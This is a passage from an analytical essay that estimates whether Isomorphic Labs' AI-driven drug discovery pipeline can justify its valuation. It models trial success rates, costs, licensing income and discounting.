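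Difficulty finding patients for trials could still slow the company down. Roland (2026) writes in *Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal on AI-Enabled Programs* that development times in 2025 matched the longest of the past decade, and names patient enrolment as a critical reason. The IQVIA Institute also found that gaps between trials grew by three months.

Money is the tighter limit. At the stage costs above, 200 candidates a year would eventually cost $16.7 billion annually, and the $5 billion from the Series C would last less than four months at that rate.

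Isomorphic could avoid most of this by selling its designs. Novartis paid $12.5 million upfront for each of its first three targets. Two hundred such contracts a year would bring in $2.5 billion annually. Even if the designs cost nothing to make, that income would be worth about $21 billion at a 12% discount rate. Milestone payments and royalties would add to that value, but drug companies probably wouldn't buy 200 designs a year at this price, especially if cheaper software can produce similar ones.

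### The investors' best case

Investors' best argument is that the effects of several moderate improvements multiply, so they don't need to assume hundreds of drugs or a 50% success rate.

The evidence is strongest for Phase 1. Roland reports that small companies' AI-enabled programs had a 75% Phase 1 success rate over the latest three years. Their Phase 2 success rate was no better than at similar companies. The sample is small. In Vivo notes that companies now often stop weak drugs in Phase 1 deliberately, so a high pass rate could mean that AI companies are less strict. But the weak drugs they let through would have lowered their Phase 2 success rate, and Roland found no such drop.

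*AI Can Now Design Drugs in Seconds*, an essay published after the release of IsoDDE, estimates that better Phase 1 results could raise the overall success rate from 5–10% to 9–18%, which it calls "an improvement, not a revolution". Improvement in Phase 2 would be worth more. According to IQVIA's *Enhancing the Efficiency of Pharmaceutical R&D*, moving from a median Phase 2 success rate to one in the top quarter can save $383 million per approved drug.

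Drugs for harder targets could sell more because they would face less competition. Deloitte found that drugs with new mechanisms made up 53% of the forecast value of late-stage drugs in 2025, up from 35% a year earlier. Most of that came from new obesity drugs, though, which Isomorphic is not working on. Large molecules such as antibodies account for 64% of the forecast value, which is a good reason for the company to expand beyond small molecules.

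Faster design brings the profits closer. Svennebring and Wikberg treat discovery as a process with a fixed chance, d, of producing a candidate each year. If the team searches until it succeeds, the wait multiplies the value of the eventual candidate by

d / (d + r)

If the search for a candidate takes six years on average, d is one-sixth, and the multiplier at a 12% discount rate is 0.58. If it takes one year on average, the multiplier is 0.89. Cutting the average search from six years to one makes a new program about 54% more valuable before costs, which is a smaller gain than doubling the chance of approval would bring.

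One illustrative case combines these improvements. Phase 1 success rises to 75% and Phase 2 success to 40%, which makes the overall chance of success 11%, twice the usual figure. Each drug is worth $7.5 billion at launch instead of $5 billion. After costs, a program is worth $256 million, more than four times its previous value, and the current 20 are worth $5.1 billion. To justify the remaining $40 billion, Isomorphic would need about 20 new candidates a year, starting next year. If slow discovery delayed the first of them by another five years, it would need 35 a year.

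Twenty candidates a year is a believable number for a company that already has more than 20 programs. They would eventually cost about $2.3 billion a year, so the Series C would pay for a good part of the early expansion. But hard targets might eliminate the company's advantage in Phase 2. If its Phase 2 success rate fell back to 29%, it would need about 32 candidates a year.

The industry's record is a reason for caution about all these gains. *Integration of microphysiological systems with computational and digital twin modeling* notes that the number of new drugs per billion dollars of research has halved about every nine years since 1950, despite great advances in science and technology. Deloitte's *Weight loss drugs boom drives pharma R&D returns* says AI has not yet reduced research costs across the industry and is probably adding to them. Isomorphic may do better because it built its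 organisation around AI, while most companies in the industry added AI to an existing one.

The hardest assumption to justify in the best case is that each drug would sell about $3.2 billion a year, over five times Deloitte's average. With average sales, a program would lose $14 million even at the doubled success rate. If all the best-case assumptions held, two of Isomorphic's drugs would be approved in a typical year. By about 2046, it would have about 24 drugs on the market with combined sales of around $75 billion a year, which would put it among today's largest drug companies.
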